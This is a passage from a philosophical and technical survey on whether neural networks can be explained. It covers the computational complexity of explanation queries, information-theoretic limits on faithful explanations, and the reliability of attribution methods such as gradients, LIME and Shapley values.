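Barceló and colleagues apply the queries to three kinds of model. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can merge. Perceptrons compute one weighted sum and output 1 if it reaches a threshold. Multilayer networks have hidden layers of ReLU neurons. In the table, "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

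| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A computer can easily answer the smallest-change query for a perceptron by ranking its inputs. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 4, and all three inputs are on, for a total of 9. Turning off x₁, the input with the largest weight, leaves 4, which isn't enough to change the output. Turning off x₂ as well leaves 1, so the smallest change is two flips. Ranking doesn't work for f because, when both of its inputs are on, flipping either one changes the output but flipping both changes it back. Multilayer networks can compute any logical formula, so questions about them can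 be as hard as questions about those formulas.

The results mostly fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks, but they don't rank trees and linear models against each other. Perceptrons and multilayer networks tie on counting, though perceptrons have two advantages that multilayer networks lack. Counting is easy if a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and good approximations are available whatever the weights.

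Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depths. Explaining a network is already hard with only a few layers, so they use finer complexity classes, which isolate the effect of a single quantity such as the number of flips. They show that the smallest-change query is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the weights don't have too many digits and that an unproved but standard kind of assumption about these classes holds.

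### Hard combinations of easy parts

Some recent results come close to a formal version of Søgaard's test. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, combine models that are easy to explain into ensembles, which vote on the output. Two linear models are enough to make the smallest-change query NP-complete. The proof relies on the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact target. If the target is 100, one linear model can test whether the chosen numbers total at least 100 and the other whether they total at most 100, so together they test for exactly 100.

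Ensembles with an unlimited number of members remain hard to explain even when the size of each member is limited. Ensembles with a fixed number of decision trees are much easier to explain, and most of the queries are in P even if the trees are large. Interpretability therefore doesn't depend on size alone, since a few large trees are easier to explain than two linear models.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) directly vary the interactions between inputs in neural additive models. In their basic form, these models give each input its own small network and add up the results. Earlier work had shown how to find a smallest sufficient reason for such a model using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that an output stays the same for a whole range of inputs. The number of calls to the verifier grows only in proportion to the size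 of the problem. Refaeli and colleagues prove that if the small networks can each take several inputs, finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network, even with a fixed limit on how many inputs each one takes.

The problem becomes manageable again if the interacting inputs fall into small, separate groups. (If a interacts with b, and b with c, all three belong to one group.) Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, using models in which pairs of inputs could interact. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, their method took 40 seconds on average and found sufficient reasons containing 20% of the inputs. A simpler search that discarded inputs one at a time took 22 minutes and found reasons containing 32%. Both methods' guarantees cover only small changes to the inputs outside the sufficient reason. On data about bicycle rentals, the method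 of Refaeli and colleagues solved every case when up to three inputs could interact, but had much more trouble with four because the groups were larger.

These results suggest that Søgaard and Zerilli are each partly right. Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, so it gives no reason to think that any small model is opaque. But the work grows so fast because the parts of a network cannot be considered separately. Premise (1) is therefore more plausible if "too complex" means that too many parts depend on one another than if it means that there are too many parameters.

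### Worst cases and trained networks

If P and NP differ, no efficient method can answer an NP-complete query correctly for every network. The proofs use networks constructed to encode difficult puzzles, which training might never produce, so the results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case.

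Even approximately optimal explanations can be hard to compute in the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) score a counterfactual explanation by how far the new output is from the desired one, plus a penalty for changing the input, so lower scores are better. For networks with 0-or-1 inputs, one hidden layer and n neurons, they prove that no efficient method can guarantee a score within 2ⁿ times the best possible, again assuming that P and NP differ. This factor allows less slack than it seems to, because the best score can be very close to zero. They also stress that such explanations can still be useful despite this hardness. Methods that offer no guarantee often find good explanations, and Artelt and colleagues recommend studying average cases instead of worst cases.

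A hard problem can also become easy when some quantity in it stays small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, a 2025 analysis of several kinds of model, looks for efficient methods that work when the explanation is short or the model contains few rules. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports computing verified explanations for real image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters in about an hour per image. However, engineers had trained these networks specifically to make verification easier, and the method uses a relaxed definition of an explanation, which allows for inputs whose effect the verifier cannot determine.

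The amount of computation needed to explain a model's decisions is also an imperfect guide to whether people can understand the model. A computer can quickly find the smallest input change that alters the output of a decision tree with a million branches, but no person could take in the tree. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that smallest sufficient reasons can be hard for a computer to find even for basic neural additive models when the inputs are continuous, yet a person can read each input's contribution off a plotted curve. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and these cases support their caution.

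The queries are also limited to inputs and outputs, so each has the same answer for f as for g. Someone who could answer them all instantly might still not know how either network works. Finding the parts of a network that carry out a computation would reveal more, but that is hard in the worst case too.

The queries in the table also concern one prediction at a time, whereas internal opacity is about why a network gives its outputs in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that some general questions are easier to answer than the corresponding questions about a single prediction. One such question is which set of inputs is usually enough to settle the output, averaged over a fixed dataset. Adding an input to the set never lowers this average, so a computer can start with all the inputs and discard them one by one until discarding any more would take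 the average below the required level. This is efficient for any model, including a neural network, while the corresponding problem for a single prediction is NP-hard. But the result is only a list of inputs. If the four training cases are equally likely and the set has to settle the output at least 90% of the time, the list is x₁ and x₂ for both f and g.

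## What an explanation must do to reduce opacity

Premise (2) in the argument for explainable AI is that an account simpler than a network can be faithful enough to give understanding. An account as complex as the network would be no easier to grasp as a whole, but a much simpler one will be wrong about the network somewhere.

### Rudin's objection

The best-known objection to post-hoc explanation comes from Rudin (2018), who writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that people use alongside the original must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and someone who can't tell which ones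 are wrong can't trust any of them.

The first step is less damaging than it sounds. If a simple explanation matched a network exactly, people could discard the network and use the explanation, which would be the best possible outcome. For example, if all inputs are 0 or 1, a person could replace the network made of a million copies of f with the rule "count the pairs with exactly one input on". The second step holds only if people don't know where the explanation is wrong. If a bank knew that an explanation of its decisions failed only for applicants under 25, it could still rely on the explanation for everyone else.

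### The limit from algorithmic information theory

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the dilemma precise with a measure from algorithmic information theory. Let N be the function that a network computes. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(N), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as N for every input. The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

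Rao treats an explanation E as another function from inputs to outputs, and proves that if K(E) is smaller than K(N) by more than a fixed constant, E and N give different outputs for at least one input. If E and N agreed on every input, the shortest program for E would also compute N. K(N) could then not be larger than K(E), which contradicts the assumption.

K(N) can be much smaller than the file that contains the network. The file for Qwen3-32B, at 16 bits per parameter, holds roughly as much data as the text of 100,000 novels. If 99% of that data were redundant, an exact account would still be as long as 1,000 novels. Nobody knows how much of the file is redundant, and no general method can calculate K.

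The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. Suppose a bank's network follows the earlier points rule, based on years in the job and missed payments, for all but 1,000 of a million possible applicants, and the exceptions follow no pattern. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,400 bits, so the points rule alone is far simpler than the network and has to differ from it. But the rule is wrong for only one applicant in 1,000. Rao distinguishes the expected error, which averages over the inputs that people actually meet, from the worst-case error. In this example the expected error is tiny, but the worst-case error is as large as it can be, because each of the 1,000 gets the opposite of what the rule predicts.

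An account can also be exact in one region and wrong elsewhere. When the two inputs of f add up to 1 or more, its output is exactly 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is simpler than the full formula for f. But when both inputs are 0, this expression gives 2, while the output of f is 0. An account that is accurate in a small enough region can also explain very little. If a credit score changes by at most 2 points for every €1,000 of income, "the score is about 40" may be right to within 2 points for everyone with nearly the same income and otherwise identical records, but it gives no reason for the score.

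Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an exact account of a language model's behaviour must be long if the model has low loss on a question with a complex answer. Someone with an exact account of the probabilities that the model gives to every possible answer could identify the right one with a code about as long as the model's loss on it, measured in bits. The account and the code together would then describe the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest description of the answer given the question. A low loss makes the code short, so the account must make up the rest. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

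Suzuki and Wang's advice is sensible, but the inequality behind it is weaker than it looks. The minimum length it sets for an explanation is never much longer than the network's answer, so it is almost nothing for a yes-or-no decision and at most about a page for a page of text. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a readable book that explains a whole language model exactly, although such a book is very unlikely to exist. The minimum can be much higher if the network's activations count as part of the output, which Suzuki and Wang allow, but few people want an exact account of every activation. Most people hope for partly faithful explanations, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

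### How much to leave out

If every short account of a complex network has errors, the practical problem is how many errors to accept in return for how much brevity. Søgaard compares this to summarising a novel: a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full page. He treats the choice of an explanation as a minimisation problem, which one can write as

minimise D(N, E) + λ · S(E)

D(N, E) is the discrepancy between the network and the explanation, S(E) is the size of the explanation, and the weight λ sets how much discrepancy is worth accepting for a given reduction in size. Engineers often train networks in a similar way, by adding a complexity penalty to the loss.

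Suppose that the bank's network refuses 60% of applicants, that the points rule takes 300 bits to write down, and that λ is 0.001 percentage points per bit:

| Account of the bank's network | Applicants it gets wrong | Size in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone is refused" | 40% | 10 | 40.01 |
| The points rule | 0.1% | 300 | 0.4 |
| The points rule and a list of the exceptions | 0% | 11,700 | 11.7 |

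The points rule wins easily. With a weight of 1, "Everyone is refused" would win, and with a weight of one millionth, the complete account would. The right weight depends on what people want the explanation for. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that researchers looking for a fault in a network need a more faithful explanation than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

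### The same outputs from a different process

So far, discrepancy has meant a difference in outputs. But two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both output 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n. "It keeps a running total" describes only the first program, but no list of outputs could reveal this. Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish the programs either, because it is a property of the function they both compute.

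An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different features from the model. Rudin considers this a more important problem than the occasional wrong output. Most models that predict whether people will be arrested again use their age and criminal history but not their race. In the data that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A simple rule based on race could therefore reproduce many of the predictions, and an explanation method might produce the false explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," even though the model never used race.

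According to Rudin, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a weighted sum that included race, and mistakenly took this to show that COMPAS itself depended on race. She argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through age and criminal history. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

An explanation that matches outputs well can therefore be wrong about the process. The points rule, by contrast, gets 1,000 applicants wrong but correctly describes how the bank's network treats everyone else. An explanation that describes the process correctly but gets a few outputs wrong reduces internal opacity more than one that matches every output but misdescribes the process.

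### Useful falsehoods in science and medicine

Scientists often learn from accounts that they know to be false, and the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that people can learn about networks in the same way. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, would be exactly true only if molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. Students still learn something about gases from it. Biologists have used a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Neither assumption is true of bats, but the model lets biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours from everything else that affects a bat's survival.

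Critics of post-hoc methods argue that an explanation can't give significant understanding if it works differently from the network and sometimes doesn't match its output. Fleisher accepts that post-hoc explanations have both faults but denies that the conclusion follows. His main example is LIME, which approximates a network near one input with a weighted sum small enough for people to grasp. The sum gives unimportant features a weight of zero, which shows people that those features made no real difference, and it ignores large changes to the input. A loan applicant might learn from it how a slightly higher income would have affected the decision, without considering how the network treats people with ten times the debt.

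Fleisher's argument refutes the claim that a false explanation can never give understanding. But physicists know roughly where the gas law fails. Its error for air is far below 1% at ordinary pressure and large at several hundred atmospheres, and the more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for the forces that the gas law leaves out. People who use LIME on a network usually have no comparable knowledge of its errors. Fleisher admits that current methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output, and thinks people should judge explanations by the standards they apply to other scientific models, such as how well they predict. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also starts from idealisation in science, but finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations suffer from "idealization failure", and suggests ways to reduce it.

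Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out conditions for understanding why something is the case. A person must have an explanation that is correct in central respects, accept it, be able to draw inferences from it, and be justified in accepting it. Beisbart is concerned with understanding the world, but the conditions are just as reasonable for understanding a network. They allow for heavy idealisation, so Fleisher's examples can meet the correctness condition. Justification is harder to supply. If LIME ranks income first and happens to be right, the applicant still doesn't understand the refusal unless someone has good reason to think that LIME is reliable in this case.

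Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend such methods on more practical grounds. They observe that human experts often reach a judgement in one way and explain it in another, and people rely on their explanations anyway. In one experiment they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on X-rays when they also had saliency maps, and were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how changes to the input would affect a model's outputs. Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about how a company designed and tested its system.

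The second experiment bears more directly on opacity than the first. A saliency map can improve a diagnosis by drawing a radiologist's attention to a neglected part of an X-ray, without showing how the network works. But someone who can predict how the outputs will change understands something about the network. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding. It is more than most people have of a black box, though less than knowing what the neurons do.

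### Explanations as hypotheses

Premise (2) can therefore be true of an explanation that is wrong in places, but only if people have evidence that it is right where it matters. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that explanations of AI should be testable in the way scientific explanations are. Their example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. When scientists identified vitamin C as the active ingredient in the 1930s, they could explain the failures. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective. Knowing that lemons cure scurvy had been good enough for the usual cases, but sailors couldn't use it to predict the exceptions. Likewise, if an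 explanation merely fits a network's usual outputs, people can't use it to predict when the network will behave differently.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a model, or part of one, as explainable if someone can offer a hypothesis about its behaviour and a way to check it that the intended audience accepts. Different audiences may accept different evidence, such as a proof or an experiment. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, recommends several complementary tests that suit the explanation's stated aim, including experiments that could refute the explanation.

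Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, go further and ask what a whole scientific theory of a black-box model would look like, one that could answer many different questions about the model. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory only has to be right about what people can observe. This can require much more of a theory of a neural network than of a theory about subatomic particles, because researchers with full access to the network can observe every activation.

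Full access also makes networks unusually good subjects for experiments. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input, changing one pixel or switching off one neuron while keeping everything else the same. Biologists studying a colony of bats can't do this. But these experiments only test claims about the network, not claims about how it relates to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, warn that even a faithful explanation of a reliable network doesn't show that the phenomenon works as the network does.

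### Intervention, agreement and use

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change something in the network and see whether the explanation predicts the result. The explanation "the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are on" fits the outputs of both f and g in all four training cases. It also predicts that switching off one particular neuron (an experiment called ablation) will change the output from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on and leave the other three outputs unchanged. This prediction is correct for f. The explanation is false of g, because switching off either of g's neurons leaves the output at 0 when both inputs are on and changes it from 1 to 0 in one of the cases where a single input is on.

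Changing the input can also expose a false explanation. If altering only the race recorded in a defendant's file never affects the risk score, the model doesn't use that entry, even if a rule based on race fits its scores well.

Researchers usually don't have a correct explanation to compare a new one with. Schuster and Boge therefore recommend checking whether different methods give the same explanation in comparable contexts, since methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each of three methods picks out the wrong input 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in only 0.8% of cases, but this could rise to 20% if they share a flaw. Rudin notes, for example, that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so several of them could all highlight the outline of an object that the network hardly used.

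For this reason, Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent results when researchers apply it to closely related cases. A method that fails this requirement adds little to any agreement among methods. Meeting it isn't enough, since a method can be consistently wrong. Researchers can also test the methods on small networks such as f, where they already know the right explanation. Disagreement between two methods doesn't always mean that one is wrong, because they may address different questions. For example, "Income mattered most" and "one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision" can both be true.

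An explanation must also be useful to a person. A printout of all the parameters of Qwen3-32B would be perfectly faithful but would not help anyone understand the model. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) calls experiments with people the "gold standard" for claims of explainability and finds that researchers hardly ever run them.

Such experiments have to measure more than whether people feel satisfied. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which placebo explanations, which contained no real information, could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Simulatability is a better measure, and researchers can test it by comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't. The test cases should include some for which rival explanations give different predictions. For example, researchers can set both inputs to 0.5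 to test whether people can tell f from g.

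## Scoring the inputs: gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Premise (3) in the argument for explainable AI is that post-hoc methods give faithful accounts of real networks. The most widely used are feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts might be entries in a loan application, such as income and missed payments, or pixels in a photograph, whose scores together form a saliency map.

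"Contributed" can mean several things, and the methods differ in what they measure. The small exclusive-or network f shows the differences well, because anyone can check its scores by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output to explain is the 0 that f gives when both inputs are on, at (1, 1).

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to one input while the others stay fixed:

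score of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

When the inputs of f add up to more than 1, its output is 2 − x₁ − x₂, so at (1, 1) the gradient is −1 for each input. This correctly predicts that lowering either input from 1 to 0.9 would raise the output by 0.1. However, the prediction is only guaranteed to be accurate for tiny changes. If both inputs go down to 0, the gradient predicts an output of 2, but the actual output is 0.

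Gradients can also miss inputs that matter. If a network is already certain that a photograph shows a dog, small changes to the dog's pixels may hardly affect the output. Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the input x with a baseline b, a reference input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in that input:

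score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

These scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness. For f with a baseline of (0, 0), both gradients are +1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second half. Each gradient averages 0, so both inputs score 0.

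LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It chooses a constant a and scores w₁ and w₂ that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − a − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂)² + a penalty for using many inputs

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Suppose the copies are the four possible combinations of 0 and 1, all weighted equally. The best fit is then a constant 0.5, and both scores are 0. If each input set to 0 instead halves a copy's weight, both scores become −1/3 (ignoring the penalty). If all the copies lie very close to (1, 1), both scores are −1, the same as the gradient. Whoever runs LIME has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original, and for f that choice determines the scores.

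Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. SHAP is a popular tool that applies them to models. The inputs take on their actual values one at a time, and an input's score is the average change in the output when its turn comes, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

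In this formula, n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. In the simplest version, the other inputs have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ raises the output of f from 0 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it comes second. Its score is therefore 0, and so is x₂'s.

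| Method | What the score measures | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the output responds to a tiny change in the input | −1 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | The input's share of the change in output along a straight line from the baseline | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, four cases weighted equally | The input's weight in the weighted sum that best imitates the network | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | The average change in output when the input takes its actual value | 0 and 0 |

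### Why inputs that matter can score zero

Switching off either input at (1, 1) would change the output from 0 to 1, so both inputs matter. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still give each input a score of 0, because the scores must add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), which is 0, and inputs that play identical roles must get equal scores. Any method that meets both constraints must give the same result. The underlying problem is that one number per input cannot express how each input's effect depends on the other.

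At (1, 0), where f outputs 1, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives the same scores. Changing x₂ to 1 would change the output to 0, but x₂ still scores 0 because it is already at its baseline value. Replacing it with the baseline changes nothing, and neither method ever runs the network on (1, 1). Similarly, if a bank's baseline is an applicant with no missed payments, every applicant with a clean record will score 0 for missed payments, even if one missed payment would have led to a refusal.

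SHAP usually avoids a single baseline by averaging over real data. If the four cases are equally common, the average output of f is 0.5. Both inputs then score 0.25 at (1, 0) and −0.25 at (1, 1), so x₂ does get credit. But these scores explain why the output differs from the average, not from f(0, 0).

Averaging raises a new problem when inputs are correlated. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) compares the two most popular ways to average. Marginal averaging fills in the missing inputs with values from any case in the data, while conditional averaging uses only cases that match the known inputs. Suppose half of all borrowers have a high income and a large house, and the other half have neither. A network outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, regardless of the house. For a borrower with both, marginal averaging gives income a score of 0.5 and the house a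 score of 0. Conditional averaging gives each 0.25, because the income can be inferred from the house.

Conditional averaging can therefore credit an input that the network never uses. Rudin warned about this error in the case of race and predictions of rearrest. Marginal averaging avoids it, but only by running the network on combinations that never occur and that it wasn't trained on, such as a high income without a large house.

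### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should look different for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

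Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant discards negative numbers as it works backwards through the ReLUs, and its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no training or network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers, even though the ranking of the pixels from most positive to most negative was no longer related to the original. This is partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always scores 0, so the digit stands out whatever the network does. Someone judging by eye could easily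 mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. If a photograph shows a single bird, a good explanation and an edge detector may well pick out the same pixels, so the original test can fail a method that isn't useless. The two-object images are also a better test because researchers know in advance which object determines the label.

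### What people can infer from a score

An input with a score of zero can still affect the output, as the scores of f at (1, 1) show. People often assume that it can't, and that raising an input with a positive score would raise the output. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

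Bilodeau and colleagues prove something much stronger. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network's output rises or falls as one input increases slightly, and has only the input's score to go on. Specificity is the user's chance of being right about the networks whose output rises, and sensitivity is the chance of being right about those whose output falls. Both are for the least favourable network of each kind. The theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that if a network just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For all such methods,

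specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see for a network with one input. Completeness then fixes the score as the output minus the average output over the baseline data. Suppose two networks both output 5 for a given input, but near that input one network's output rises as the input increases and the other's falls. An engineer can make both networks average 3 over the baseline data by adjusting their outputs far from that input. Both scores are then 2, so they can't be used to tell the networks apart. The proof requires only that the family of networks allows such adjustments, as ReLU networks of moderate size do. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they don't depend on a baseline, and they are reliable if the change in the input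 is small enough.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied inputs by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores correctly indicated which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was especially sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method beat chance by much on the three image datasets. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each test concerned a single pixel and people normally look at whole regions of a saliency map.

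Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, calling an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, given what the user already knows. If the user knows that a model is a weighted sum, its output and gradient at one point determine its output everywhere else. This no longer holds if the function can have even tiny ripples. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11.

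Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative if the gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Likewise, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth. They conjecture that explanations of single outputs can be useful across all inputs only if the model is already simple.

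In the result about gradients, "simple" means that the gradient changes slowly. A network with billions of parameters could meet this condition and still be impossible to survey, so the result does not show that these methods work only on models people could understand without them. But a score means little without some evidence of how smoothly the network behaves near the input. Researchers can gather this evidence by testing the network on nearby inputs.

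### Relevance and Shapley values

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs whose values guarantee the output. The paper counts an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason that would no longer guarantee the output if any input were removed from it.

Their main example is a decision tree with four inputs. It outputs 1 if x₁ is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the output is 0, and it would be 0 even if x₁ were on, because x₂, x₃ and x₄ being off is enough to guarantee it. x₁ is therefore irrelevant, yet it ranks as the most important input, with a Shapley value of 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others.

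Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 functions of four on-off inputs that don't always give the same output. They report how many functions have each problem for at least one of their 16 possible inputs. Their counts also give the share of individual cases, meaning a function together with one input, which is much lower for the more serious problems:

| Problem | Functions affected | Cases affected |
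|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant input has a score of 0 | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Most functions of this kind look nothing like what a network would learn, so these percentages don't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of on-off inputs, not only small ones.

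The score of x₁ in the example is calculated correctly. The tree's output averages 3/16 over all 16 inputs and 3/8 over those with x₁ off. The score is positive because having x₁ off makes an output of 1 more likely, but this does not help someone who wants to know what made the output 0. Comparing only scores with the same sign does not always avoid this confusion. Marques-Silva and Huang found that in 12% of the functions an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

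Two years later, the same researchers and a colleague traced the fault to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the average output with a test, setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. For the decision tree, x₁ then scores 0 and the other inputs 1/3 each. For f, both inputs score 1/2 at (1, 1), and also at (1, 0), where the ordinary method overlooked x₂.

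These scores match relevance much better, but they are never negative, so they don't show the direction of an input's effect on the output. They are also hard to compute, since checking whether a set of inputs guarantees a network's output is coNP-complete. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds that replacements of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the original scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this difficulty by checking a sample of cases instead of all possible inputs, so the scores may be correct for the sample without being correct for the model.

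### Disagreement between methods and between networks

The methods often disagree because they measure different things. Günther and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which methods tended to give widely different results for the same model. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their new scores with those from the SHAP tool on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, looking mainly at the five highest-ranked inputs. They found "essentially no correlation" between the rankings. This confirms that the choice of v(S) greatly affects the rankings, though it can't show which ranking is better.

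Scores can also change when the method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a credit model with two strongly correlated inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrained the model 20 times, changing only the random starting point, SHAP could rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The reason given to a refused applicant would then depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

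Caraker and colleagues prove that when inputs are interchangeable in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put all the inputs in order, all at once. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie between inputs that cannot be separated.

Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each model. Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, just as f and g compute the same answers in different ways. The instability therefore comes more from training than from the explanation method. An average over 25 models is useful to a scientist who wants to know which inputs are informative, but one particular model refused an applicant, and the average might not describe how that model works.

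### Language models

It is harder to define what a score describes when the model is a language model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the "prediction" could be the score of the next token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The "features" could be tokens or larger units of text. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because integrated gradients require many passes through a model that may have a trillion parameters.

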